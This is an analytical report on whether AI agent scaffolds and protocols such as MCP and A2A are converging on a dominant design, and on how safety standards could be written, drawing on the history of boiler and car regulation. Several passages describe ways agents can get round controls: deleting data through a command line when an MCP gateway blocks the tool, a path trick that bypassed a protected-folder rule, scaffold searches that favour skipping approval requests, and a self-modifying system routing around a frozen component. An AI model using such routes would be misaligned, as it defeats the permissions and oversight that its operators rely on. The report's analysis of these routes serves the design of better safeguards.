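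The maintainers have marked three features for removal: Roots, which lets a client tell a server which folders it can use; Sampling, which lets a server use the client's model; and Logging. Under the new policy, all three must keep working until at least 28 July 2027. If the maintainers can then remove them without another round of rewriting, that will strengthen the case that MCP has matured.

Several of the July changes affect oversight. Requests over the internet must now show the method and the tool's name in a header, outside the main message. A gateway, a program placed between agents and servers, can therefore block a tool without reading the whole request. Servers must reject a request if the header and message don't match. Servers may now question the user only while handling a request from the client, so every prompt can be traced to something the user or agent started.

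By contrast, the removal of Logging means that a safety standard requiring a log of every tool call could not rely on MCP's core to provide it. The maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, a general system for recording what software does, as one replacement, and it may produce better records. Additions to the specification need a matching test in a shared conformance suite before they become final. These tests can show that software follows the message rules, but not that a tool is safe.

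### Protocols for other layers

Most agent protocols solve different problems at different layers, as Green (2026) points out in *AI Agent Standards*, so having many of them does not necessarily mean that the field is fragmented. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets separately built agents exchange work. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes how an agent publishes an agent card, which lists what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result.

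Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let anyone reading a card check who issued it and whether it has been altered. The signature does not show that the agent has the abilities listed on the card or that its answers are correct. If each agent in a chain accepts the previous one's output as fact, an early mistake can reach the user looking well supported.

In May 2025, *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* warned that agents were heading toward fragmented and incompatible ecosystems. Since then, several projects have merged or moved closer together. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together on MCP Apps, the extension for interactive displays, which builds partly on OpenAI's earlier system.

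More than 150 organisations back A2A, and the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is adding it so that phone assistants can start messages and calls. A2A is therefore in real use, but the foundation does not report how many tasks agents exchange through it. An agent that works only with its own helper agents does not need A2A, because one developer controls both sides, so the protocol is more useful between agents from different companies.

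AGENTS.md and skills are text files rather than rules for exchanging messages, so developers can support them with very little work. This helps explain why competitors copied Claude Code's skills so quickly. But a common file format does not make agents behave alike. If a line in AGENTS.md forbids changes to a customer database, the model may still overlook or misread it. A permission rule in the scaffold can block the change even if the model attempts it.

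Payment and identity protocols are at an earlier stage. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). A shopping agent and a merchant's agent use A2A to discuss products, prices and delivery, and AP2 handles payment authorisation. The foundation set up working groups on agentic commerce and on identity and trust in early 2026. In October its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said that members were still asking how agents prove their identity, how anyone verifies their actions and who is accountable for them.

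Older standards bodies influence these protocols through work they began for other purposes. MCP's authorisation rules list ten specifications, eight of them from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Two of the eight are still drafts, including the version of OAuth that the whole procedure depends on. MCP also uses Trace Context, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for labelling related requests. An investigator can use these labels to follow a tool call from the host to the server and on to any other service the server contacted.

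### Working without a tool protocol

Critics of MCP argue that a capable agent can use existing interfaces by typing commands, writing programs or operating a screen as a person does. Some coding agents, including mini-swe-agent and Pi, already rely on command-line programs.

One objection is that MCP takes up too much of the model's context window. Suppose a user connects ten servers with 20 tools each, and each tool's description takes 150 tokens. Loading them all would use 30,000 tokens, or 15% of a 200,000-token window, before the user had asked for anything. An agent with a command line can read a program's help text only when it needs that program. It can also process data before the data enters the context window. If the task is to find the three largest of 5,000 invoices, a script can print just those three, whereas a simple MCP tool might return all 5,000 records.

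MCP's defenders can answer that this is a flaw in the host. A host can load descriptions only when they are relevant, and a script can call MCP tools as easily as anything else. The July specification also lets clients store and reuse lists of tools. These measures help, but they make an MCP host more complicated, and simplicity is much of the appeal of a command line.

A second objection is that services already have interfaces for programs, called APIs. In *API standards for AI agents*, Mitchell (2026) notes that agents can discover and call APIs on their own, with the documentation as context, and describes existing, "boring" technology as "a massive multiplier". Mitchell also holds that conventions agreed in advance reduce errors, so this is an argument for older standards.

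Anthropic itself is investing in several ways for agents to connect to services. In May 2026 it bought Stainless, whose software turns an API description into SDKs, command-line programs and MCP servers (Anthropic, 2026). When one description can produce all three, a service can easily add MCP support or drop it if agents stop using it.

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that agents could open up platforms whose owners prefer to keep them closed. An agent that can operate a website does not need the owner to provide a server for agents, although the owner may try to block it. The paper also describes SOAP and WSDL, part of a comprehensive set of standards for connecting business software in the early 2000s, with additions for security and reliable delivery. Large companies supported these standards, but many developers later preferred simpler interfaces that used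 ordinary web requests. MCP could also lose developers to simpler alternatives if its extensions make it too complicated.

The routes also differ in how easily software can check an action before it happens.

| Route | What the service must provide | What a permission check can see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An MCP server | A tool's name and labelled inputs | Many tool descriptions can crowd the context window |
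| Command line | A command-line program | Text that may combine several commands | The check must work out what the commands will do |
| Code that calls an API | An API and documentation | A program that may send many requests | Its effects may depend on data it has not yet fetched |
| Screen | Its usual website or app | A click or some typing | It is slow, and a new layout can confuse the agent |

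Different products will probably favour different routes. A coding agent usually has a command line already, but a chat app often doesn't. The chat app also needs to reach a user's accounts without holding the user's passwords, so MCP has a stronger position there.

Many agents can reach the same service in several ways, which limits what a rule attached to one protocol can achieve. If a company uses its MCP gateway to block the tool that deletes calendar events, but leaves the agent with a command line and a saved key for the calendar's API, the agent can still delete events without sending an MCP message. To prevent that, the company would also have to restrict the key or the network addresses that the agent's sandbox can reach.

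## Could stronger models undo the convergence?

Stronger models could undo some of the convergence, in some layers more easily than in others. They already do work that once required elaborate scaffolds, and so far this has favoured the plain loop over other designs. AI that writes scaffolds could do more to make designs diverge, because developers who can easily produce a custom design have less reason to adopt a common one. The need for records, permissions and isolation depends much less on how capable the model is.

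### Models that absorb their scaffolds

Scaffolds used to direct models as they planned, ran and repaired code over many turns. Developers now train models inside an agent loop and reward them for doing this work. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) suggests that this training replaces much of the scaffold, a hypothesis the paper calls "Post-training ate the harness".

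Researchers tested scaffolds on past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build machine-learning systems. They changed one part of the scaffold at a time and kept the model, hardware and time limit the same.

| Change to the scaffold | Result |
|---|---|
| Files and a command line in place of a chat interface | The largest improvement in the study |
| Four strategies for choosing which earlier attempt to build on | No significant difference between them |
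| One long session in which the agent directs its own search | More medals than with any of the four strategies |
| Helper agents added to that session | Medals in 45.2% of runs, compared with 55.7% without helpers |
| Three independent agents in parallel | Medals in 52.4% of runs |
| Three parallel agents that can message one another | Medals in 33.3% of runs |

Brilliantov and colleagues then compared the single long session, which they named Malena, with four published scaffolds on 30 competitions. With the model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of runs, compared with 47.1% for the best of the other scaffolds. None of the four significantly outperformed Malena with any leading model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, a scaffold that searches a tree of possible solutions had a higher average than Malena, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

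Results from the DeepSeek V4 models suggest that training matters more than size. The preview versions gained almost nothing from having a command line, while the final versions, which had a similar base but more training as coding agents, clearly benefited. This evidence comes from one model family, and many of the study's other comparisons have wide uncertainty ranges. Malena also used more computing per run than some rivals. Its model calls cost about $12, compared with $2 for a scaffold called AiScientist, because it kept resending one long history.

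These results count against tree searches and fixed pipelines, the main alternatives to the reason-and-act loop. Absorption has therefore strengthened the loop's position as the leading candidate for a dominant design. It would weaken that position only if models also took over the loop itself or the job of managing context. OpenAI's Codex model has begun to manage its own context. If other models do the same, scaffolds could look more alike because their differences have moved into the models, where nobody can read them as source code.

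### Where scaffolds still help

Malena runs on OpenCode, so it is less bare than it sounds. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenCode as its complex scaffold and compared it with the command-line agent mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests fixing faults in existing software, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest.

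The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a whole program. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.88 to 51.68. The command-line agent often tested the original program too much or too little before writing its own version. In one case it ran 133 of these tests and passed 25% of the final checks, while a scaffold with specialised helpers ran 43 and passed 68%.

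The two studies are compatible. A strong model may not need a search program on top of OpenCode, but it can still benefit from OpenCode's own tools on a large, unfamiliar task. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models specifically on repair tasks, which have been popular benchmarks for years. If so, models learn to do what the scaffold did on tasks they were trained on, and scaffolds remain useful for newer tasks. The ProgramBench results may not fully apply to ordinary use, because the models ran without extended reasoning and with fewer steps than the benchmark normally allows.

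A better scaffold can help a model succeed more often without enabling it to solve harder tasks. If a model solves a task on 2% of attempts, it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. A scaffold that raises its success rate to 50% has therefore mostly made an existing ability more reliable. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, measured this on a test of predicting criminal charges. With an optimised scaffold, a small model beat a larger one by 16 percentage points when each had one attempt. With 64 attempts, the larger model solved 60% of the cases and the smaller one 56%.

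Some scaffold improvements do extend what a model can do. In another experiment, across 128 runs, the original scaffold searched for the same question twice and never reached the article containing the answer. The optimised version searched for a name it had found in the first step, and answered correctly in 122 runs. A stronger model might think of the better search, but training can't help it retrieve the article unless the scaffold lets it choose what to search for.

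*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model able to carry out every step of a scaffold may still need more parameters or a longer chain of reasoning to reproduce the whole procedure by itself. Companies that use small models to save money would then keep their scaffolds, even after the largest models no longer needed them.

### Large teams of agents

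The number of pairs of agents that might exchange messages grows from three in a team of three to 499,500 in a team of 1,000. A large team therefore needs rules about who assigns work, who sees which results and what happens when two agents edit the same file. A single agent needs none of these rules, so a design that suits one agent may be a poor guide to designing a team.

Evidence on the best arrangement is thin. Brilliantov and colleagues found no benefit from simple coordination, but they leave open how to coordinate strong agents and expect that finding out will take more computing power. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, general helpers for stages such as design and repair lowered scores, while helpers with narrower jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised them by 4.5 to 5.9 points. The division of labour seems to matter more than the number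 of agents.

Teams of agents need not replace the common loop, because each agent can still run it. In Murmann and Frenken's terms, teams would add a level to the hierarchy, and designs at that level could vary for years while the individual agents stayed much the same.

### Scaffolds written by AI

Engineers usually improve a scaffold by reading failed runs, changing the code and testing it again. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave this work to a coding agent. Their method keeps the model fixed and looks for the scaffold *H* that gives the highest average score:

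maximise over *H*: E[*r*(*τ*, *x*)]

Here *x* is a task, *τ* is the record of a run on that task, *r* is the score and E is the average over tasks and runs. The search has four steps:

1. Software tests a few existing scaffolds and saves their code, scores and full records in a folder.
2. A coding agent reads the folder, looks for the causes of failures and writes new scaffolds.
3. Software checks that each new scaffold fits a fixed interface, then tests it on practice tasks.
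4. The results go into the folder, and the cycle repeats. The best scaffolds finally face tasks that the coding agent has never seen.

A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds. On three classification tests, the winning scaffold averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the best human design, and used less than a quarter as much context. The median scaffold scored 50.0 when the coding agent could read full records and 34.9 when it saw only scores, code and summaries. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved.

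Many related methods now exist. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes some that adjust only prompts and others that search over whole programs, such as SICA, an agent that edits its own code. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports large gains when strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, mainly from moving fixed steps into ordinary code and enforcing strict formats. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well different models do this work, which should make progress easier to track.

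Cheaper development makes custom scaffolds affordable for companies that run fewer tasks. If a better scaffold saves 10 cents per task and costs $5,000 to produce, it pays for itself after 50,000 tasks. If it costs $500, it does so after 5,000. But writing the code is only part of the cost. Lee and colleagues report that testing was the main use of computing in their search, and a company also has to maintain whatever scaffold it adopts.

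An AI-written scaffold can also spread to other models. One that Lee and colleagues found for mathematics problems improved five models that had played no part in the search by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Transfer to new tasks was less successful. When Kim and colleagues applied an optimised classification scaffold to three new datasets, it solved fewer cases with 64 attempts than a simple baseline on all three. If this pattern holds, AI-written scaffolds will vary more by task than by model supplier.

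Such a search improves only what the score measures. If the score counts completed tasks, the search may select a scaffold that skips requests for approval. Lee and colleagues allow for several goals, so a developer could add a penalty for unsafe actions. Keeping permissions in separate software that the search cannot edit would be more reliable.

### Agents that change themselves

Some systems continue to change after release. *Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for managing such changes to five types of resource: prompts, agents, tools, environments and memory. Each resource has a record of its name, version, code, settings and interface, and of whether the system may edit it.

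After a run, the system reflects on what went wrong, selects an editable resource, writes a new version and evaluates it. If the new version does well, the system commits it for later use and keeps the old one. In one example, the system added a tool for reading spreadsheets and checked the returned data before committing. It then needed a different way to add up the data, but the built-in agent for that job was frozen, so it created a new agent. Freezing a component therefore protects its code but doesn't guarantee that the system will keep using it.

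On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the self-modifying version scored 89.0% and the fixed version 79.1%. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the system could revise both the prompt and the answer, and 54.0% when it only reconsidered its answer. Revising both produced about 61% more output.

Keeping old versions gives limited protection. In the science test, the same model wrote and judged each change, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a model judging its own changes may accept a wrong one. Restoring an earlier version cannot recall an email or undo a payment. Restoration also depends on a trustworthy version store, and the study did not test recovery from a faulty update. Zhang and colleagues say that changes to executable code still require isolation and permissions, which the protocol does not supply.

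Self-modification can leave the connections between agents and tools intact. Under Autogenesis, a tool can keep the same MCP interface while the system replaces the code behind it. Two copies of one product could then differ internally and still connect to the same services. Dai also points out that Autogenesis's demonstration system has several elements of the common scaffold form, including defined extension points and settings for each model's quirks.

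### What stronger models still need

In reply to the absorption argument, Dai says scaffolds are becoming "thinner in coaching, thicker in durability". Durability matters more as models take on longer tasks, because interruptions become more likely and better reasoning can't recover work that the scaffold failed to save. If a computer has a 0.1% chance of crashing in any hour, a 27-hour task has about a 3% chance of interruption and a 1,000-hour task about 63%.

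The same is true of permissions and isolation. Dai reproduced a fault in deepagents that let a command bypass a rule against deleting a protected folder. The rule treated "//secrets" and "/secrets" as different places, although they are the same folder in the file system. A more careful model might not send the command, but an attacker could still get it to, so the rule has to work whatever the model does.

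However, agents that share a need can still meet it with different designs. DSH will not run a command if its sandbox is unavailable, while Pi has no sandbox and leaves users to provide a container. Dai's argument gives good reason to expect future agents to have records and access controls, but much weaker reason to expect those features to become alike across agents.

Training may also tie models to particular scaffolds. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the best scaffold in one experiment performed poorly with a model policy that did not match it. Brilliantov and colleagues had to repair two published scaffolds because their tool calls failed with GLM 5.2. Pi's developers maintain a program of almost 3,000 lines to generate a catalogue of differences between models.

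But software built for one company's models can also fit another's. On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues tested Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, and it gave the best results with both a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. Its lead over OpenCode was less than one point. Fit could also work against convergence, since each large company can train its model on its own tool format and leave smaller developers to write adapters.

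Installed tools and habits also make the existing interfaces harder to replace, as they did with QWERTY. AI makes connectors easy to rewrite, but it does less to reduce the work of retraining staff, changing approval procedures and checking that thousands of replacements behave correctly. It may therefore ease switching most for small developers and least for large organisations.

### Comparing the time scales

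Anderson and Tushman's test of dominance takes four years. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

| Period | Length | Doublings at this rate |
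|---|---|---|
| Between the two versions of agents that Barbaste and colleagues compared | 3 months | 0.8 |
| Minimum notice before MCP's maintainers remove a feature | 12 months | 3.3 |
| Anderson and Tushman's test | 4 years | 13.3 |
| Life of the dominant aircraft design of 1933–42 | 9 years | 30 |

Thirteen doublings would multiply today's 27-hour time horizon by more than 8,000, to over a century of work for one person. Nobody can say with confidence what software such a model would need, so a design that looks settled in 2026 is still far from passing the test.

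*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models do in real work. Naam calculates that extrapolations from these benchmarks give horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures internally at an 80% success rate, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, measured horizons would lag the extrapolations by about 18 months but would still double 13 times in four years. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. At half the predicted rate, horizons would double between six and seven times in four years, roughly a hundredfold increase.

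More capable models do not automatically require a new architecture. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has since doubled nearly five times, yet the most popular coding agents still use the reason-and-act loop. Disk drives also kept their basic arrangement through years of rapid progress. A four-year test is still useful, but researchers would learn more about agents if they also recorded how many model generations a design had lasted.

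### Do agents meet the conditions for a dominant design?

*The emergence of dominant designs* found that a dominant design was more likely with easy copying, weak network effects, low radicalness and heavy research spending. For agents, some of these conditions favor a dominant design and others count against one.

A dominant scaffold is more likely when scaffolds are easy to copy. Developers can read the source code of many agents and have adopted one another's features within months. Trained models are harder to copy, so copying an agent becomes harder as models take over more of the scaffold's work.

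Scaffolds meet the condition of weak network effects, because a user gains little when other people run the same loop. Protocols do not, because each new service that supports MCP makes MCP more useful to everyone else. The finding therefore implies that a dominant protocol is less likely, yet most leading products support MCP. Either MCP is an exception or a finding based on office products and household goods does not apply well to protocols.

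The radicalness of AI agents suggests that a dominant design is less likely. An agent chooses its own steps from a request in ordinary language, whereas earlier software followed steps that programmers had fixed. The relevant comparison is with the products that agents replace, even though this year's agents differ much less from last year's.

Companies are investing heavily in agent research, which is a reason to expect a dominant design. But much of that money goes to improving models, which may do more to change which scaffold works best than to settle the question.

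Three of the four conditions favour a dominant design for scaffolds, and two of the four do for protocols. Some conditions may matter much more than others, so these counts are not probabilities. Copying is probably the most important condition to watch, because it could go from encouraging convergence to working against it.

### Three possible outcomes

Most agents may come to adopt the same full architecture, from the loop to permissions and records. Strong models already do well with a plain loop, which may need only a few standard parts to support it. When Hu and colleagues added five components to mini-SWE-agent, it scored 50.3 on ProgramBench with Qwen3.7-Max, within about two points of OpenCode and Claude Code. Developers could easily copy such a package. The main obstacle is that the parts that limit and record an agent's actions still vary widely, and a hobbyist and a bank may never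 want the same ones.

Agents could instead share common interfaces but differ in their internal designs. This outcome best fits current evidence, because MCP has spread further than any complete scaffold. AI-written scaffolds would reinforce the pattern. Meta-Harness can try dozens of internal designs because they all fit the same interface, and Autogenesis can replace a tool's code without breaking its connections. The IBM System/360 shows that different designs can coexist behind fixed interfaces for years.

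The third possibility is repeated upheaval, in which each advance in models reopens the choice of both scaffold and protocol. Thirteen doublings leave plenty of room for such advances, and automatic scaffold search became practical less than a year ago. Large teams of agents could bring another break. However, this outcome would require changes that current interfaces cannot accommodate, and MCP's supporters stayed with it through the break of July 2026.

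| What to observe | One full architecture | Common interfaces, varied interiors | Repeated upheaval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new generation of models arrives | Developers change only settings | Developers rewrite interiors, but existing tools still work | Existing tools need rewriting or fall out of use |
| AI writes scaffolds for different tasks | The results resemble one another | The results differ but use the same protocols | The results bypass current protocols |
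| Developers revise permissions and records | Leading products adopt the same design | Products keep different designs that exchange information in common formats | Neither designs nor formats last |
| Companies deploy large teams of agents | One method of coordination spreads | Teams with different methods exchange work through a shared protocol | New methods keep replacing both |

New model releases provide the most frequent test, since they happen several times a year. After each release, a researcher could record which of a fixed set of tools, saved instructions and permission rules still worked, and how much of the scaffold its developers had rewritten. If the tools kept working over several releases while developers heavily rewrote the scaffolds, that would favour common interfaces over either alternative. The researcher would also need to count any new adapters that AI had written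 to keep the old tools running, since these would make the result less clear.

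## Does a safety standard need a settled design?

A design standard, which tells producers how to build something, relies heavily on a settled design. A performance standard sets a result the product must achieve, and a process standard sets out what an organisation must do while developing and running it. Both rely much less on a settled design, though they still need some fixed points. Governments have regulated some technologies before their designs settled and others long afterwards. France regulated steam boilers in 1823, when it had about 200 steam engines, but federal safety rules for American cars came four decades after carmakers had settled on the closed steel body.

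### The case for waiting

A rule about a part makes sense only if products have that part. A requirement to ask permission before using a file-deletion tool would not apply to mini-swe-agent, which has no such tool. Tests also lose value when the product keeps changing. OpenCode would have 36 new releases during a two-week audit at the release rate Ben Sghaier and colleagues recorded.

Engineers also need time to learn how a product fails. In the early nineteenth century, a popular theory of boiler explosions was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this between 1831 and 1836, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry. A safety rule based on the theory would have addressed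 a danger that didn't exist.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) favours voluntary standards for AI but warns against writing them too early. Its main example is Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a plan for computer networks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO designed much of OSI before engineers had seen what worked in practice, and the result was too complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force judged proposals by working implementations, and networks adopted its protocols instead. OSI was an interface standard, so it is only indirect evidence about safety. But a premature safety standard could do more harm than an unused network protocol, because people may trust the safety standard.

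The European Union's AI Act ran into a similar problem. Lawmakers spent more than a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would serve a particular use, then had to overhaul it after the release of ChatGPT. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with much less training computation. Mueller and Yoo use these cases to criticise government regulation, but a voluntary standard with the same threshold would have the same weakness, because it would also use training computation as a substitute for what a model can do.

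### One rule, written three ways

The argument against waiting for a settled design is that a standard can require a result or impose a duty without prescribing an architecture. For example, it could require agents to get a user's approval before deleting the user's data.

| Kind of standard | Possible wording | What must stay stable | How harm could still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The scaffold must send every call to a deletion tool to an approval component, which shows the file's name and waits for the user | The agent's tools and the place of the approval component | The agent deletes the file with a command instead |
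| Performance | In 3,000 test tasks, the agent must never delete protected data without a matching approval | The meaning of "delete" and "approval", and a way to observe both | A real task differs from the tests |
| Process | The developer must list every way the agent can delete data, test each before a release and investigate any unapproved deletion | The developer's duties | The developer overlooks one of the ways |

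The design version, which requires an approval component, is the easiest to check because an inspector can look for the component in the code. It also becomes outdated most easily. If developers found a safer arrangement, such as giving the agent only a copy of the data, the rule would still require them to install the approval component.

The performance version allows any arrangement that works, but it can require a great deal of testing. If an agent makes an unapproved deletion with probability *p* on each task, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is:

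(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests in a 300-test trial and a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 in a 3,000-test trial. The longer trial catches most such agents, but repeating it for 18 releases a week would take 54,000 runs. Developers may also build their products around the test. Vinsel's *Designing to the Test* examines how performance standards influenced the technology of American cars after 1966.

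The process version is best suited to change because the developer's duties stay the same when the loop or the model changes. But a developer can carry out every required step and still release an unsafe agent. A standard can reduce this risk by also requiring a performance test before each major release and smaller checks in between.

### Steam boilers

France wrote a design standard while boilers were still changing. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, describes the first technical solution, which scientists proposed in 1823. Each boiler would have a safety valve beyond the workers' reach and two metal plates that melted if the steam grew too hot. An official circular of 1828 added a formula for the minimum thickness of the boiler's wall:

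*t* = 0.018 × *d* × (*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the thickness in millimetres, *d* is the diameter in centimetres and *n* is the highest working pressure in atmospheres. At five atmospheres, a boiler 100 centimetres across needed a wall 10.2 millimetres thick, and a tube 10 centimetres across needed 3.7 millimetres.

The formula therefore favoured narrow tubes. Fressoz thinks the formula was important to the rise of the water-tube boiler after 1850, and that French safety rules probably did not hold back innovation. So an early design standard can encourage a new design if the standard is a formula that covers many shapes rather than a drawing of one.

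The formula did less to address wear. French mining engineers inspected the outside of a boiler once a year. British insurance companies, with no government standard to follow, inspected boilers five times a year, including once internally, and recorded how corrosion progressed. In the 1860s, about six in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both countries, but only about two in 10,000 of the British boilers that insurers inspected did. Owners who bought insurance may have been more careful anyway, but the comparison suggests that regular inspections as a product ages can protect people better than a rule about how it is built.

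American river steamboats had a dominant design before they had effective safety rules. By the late 1830s, most western steamboats used a simple high-pressure engine with a row of cylindrical boilers. Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, but the law gave inspectors no criteria, and Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Explosions per person-mile were 77% below the level projected from the earlier trend in 1853, and 42% below it in 1860. Better pumps and stronger boiler ends had spread shortly before the law, so it may not account for all of the drop.

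The water test was a performance standard that an inspector could apply to a boiler of almost any shape. The inspectors of 1838 had no such test, and a settled design had not helped them. After 1852 the US Treasury also introduced a patented device, the Evans safety guard. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats the guard as a failure that working engineers resisted.

Rules for American boilers on land took much longer. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts more than 2,000 explosions in the society's first decade, the 1880s. The federal government was reluctant to regulate industry. In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state published boiler rules in 1908. ASME then issued its own code, in a 1914 edition, over the protests of some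 manufacturers, one of whom objected to "state control of boiler design". Boilers of many sizes and capabilities were coming onto the market at the time, so ASME did not wait for them to become alike before it set a standard.

### Cars

American car makers adopted closed steel bodies from 1925, and President Johnson signed the first general federal law on car safety on 9 September 1966. Most of the obstacles in between, described in Bunch and Kubacki's *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (1978), were commercial or political. Car makers argued that careless drivers caused accidents, and that cars therefore had to be safe only for normal driving. The public, the courts and the highway safety movement accepted this. Companies nearly always put styling before safety, because managers thought that talk of safety hurt sales and that buyers would not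 pay for safer cars.

The companies also spent hardly anything on safety research, so any lack of technical knowledge was partly their own doing. This makes it hard to separate technical from political causes. Some doctors had long called for cars that would protect people in a crash. Congress held hearings in 1956, but the decisive pressure came in the 1960s, when Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the design of a General Motors car and the company's dispute with Nader drew wide publicity.

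The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* defined a safety standard as a minimum standard for vehicle "performance" that was practicable and gave objective criteria. In principle, a manufacturer could use any design that met the standard. A later rule on protecting passengers, for example, was based on what happened to a dummy in a frontal crash at 30 miles an hour.

The settled design of the car still made the rules easier to write. One of the first standards dealt with injuries from the steering column, a part that every car had. Manufacturers had done all the research behind it and considered it a good standard. Some rules also fixed details of design. When the government first allowed rectangular headlamps, it allowed only certain dimensions. Chrysler challenged the restriction in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* and lost. Fixed dimensions do let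 a driver replace a broken lamp with one from another maker.

### Was the delay technical or political?

| Product | State of the design | First substantial rules | Main influences on the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| French boilers | Still changing | 1823 | Factory owners and their neighbours were in conflict, and few boilers existed |
| US river steamboats | A dominant engine by the late 1830s | 1838, without criteria; 1852, with tests | Disasters angered the public, and engineers learned more about the causes |
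| British industrial boilers | Thousands already in use by 1817 | 1902 | Owners opposed inspection, and old boilers were hard to change |
| US boilers on land | Many sizes and types | 1908 in Massachusetts | The federal government was reluctant until a disaster prompted the state to act |
| US cars | Closed steel bodies from 1925 | 1966 | The public blamed drivers, and companies saw no profit in safety |

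A settled design did not lead directly to a safety rule in any of these cases. Accidents, public pressure and the interests of owners better explain when the rules appeared. Knowledge mattered too, but mostly knowledge of how the product failed and how to test it, which people can gain while designs still vary. These are only five cases, and all involve visible explosions or crashes. Harm from an agent, such as a quiet change to a company's records, may be harder to see, so public pressure may come later or not at all.

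### The timing problem

A government that regulates a technology early knows little about the harm the technology will do. If it waits, it may learn what to change only after people have invested too much in the existing design to switch. David Collingridge, a British academic, described this dilemma in 1980.

Waiting can make a safety standard harder to introduce, as happened with steam boilers in Britain. When Parliament considered boiler rules in 1817, applying them to thousands of existing boilers looked impractical, and exempting those boilers would have given their owners an unfair advantage over newcomers. France had fewer boilers to change because it had industrialised later.

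Even France once acted too late. In 1822 the engineer Antoine Pauwels built a gas storage tank in central Paris that was ten times the size of those in London. Neighbours and some scientists wanted it removed, but that would have meant paying heavy compensation, so the government wrote safety rules instead. Fressoz notes that the rules made such tanks safer but also legitimised them in cities across France.

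For agents, the dilemma is milder in some layers than in others. A government could wait for better evidence about loops without losing the chance to change them, because they are easy to rewrite. Protocols become harder to change as more services depend on them. If adding a safety feature cost $1,000 per connected service, the total would be $200,000 for 200 services and $20 million for 20,000. This is a reason to settle safety questions about protocols before those about scaffolds.

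An early rule can also cause the entrenchment it was meant to avoid. If the law required a particular approval component, developers would have to keep it even after they found something better. The French thickness formula remained in force for 37 years, until 1865. An expiry date or a planned review would reduce this risk but would make investments in compliance less certain.

### Should standards bodies leave the frontier alone?

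Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that traditional bodies such as ISO should not try to standardise the newest technology. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. If the time horizon of AI models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five to ten times in that period. ISO also needs broad agreement, which is hard to reach before experts know which methods work. Several interviewees said that a model's certificate could lose its value soon after an auditor issued it, because the model keeps changing.

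Roberts and Ziosi propose that these bodies handle "trailing-edge" (well-established) issues, mainly through process and management standards. Faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and industry groups, would write the detailed tests. For example, an ISO standard might require developers to test whether an agent deletes data without approval, and a safety institute might publish the test tasks and replace them as agents change.

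Roberts and Ziosi do not want to abandon traditional standards bodies, because governments already cite ISO standards in law and there are established systems for certifying compliance with them. Dividing the work between these bodies and the safety institutes is sensible, but it depends on cooperation, and Roberts and Ziosi found that links between ISO and the institutes appeared weak. Their main case was bias in language models, and countries disagree about what is fair. One interviewee said that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. Unapproved deletion is a less contested harm, so experts might agree on a standard for it sooner.

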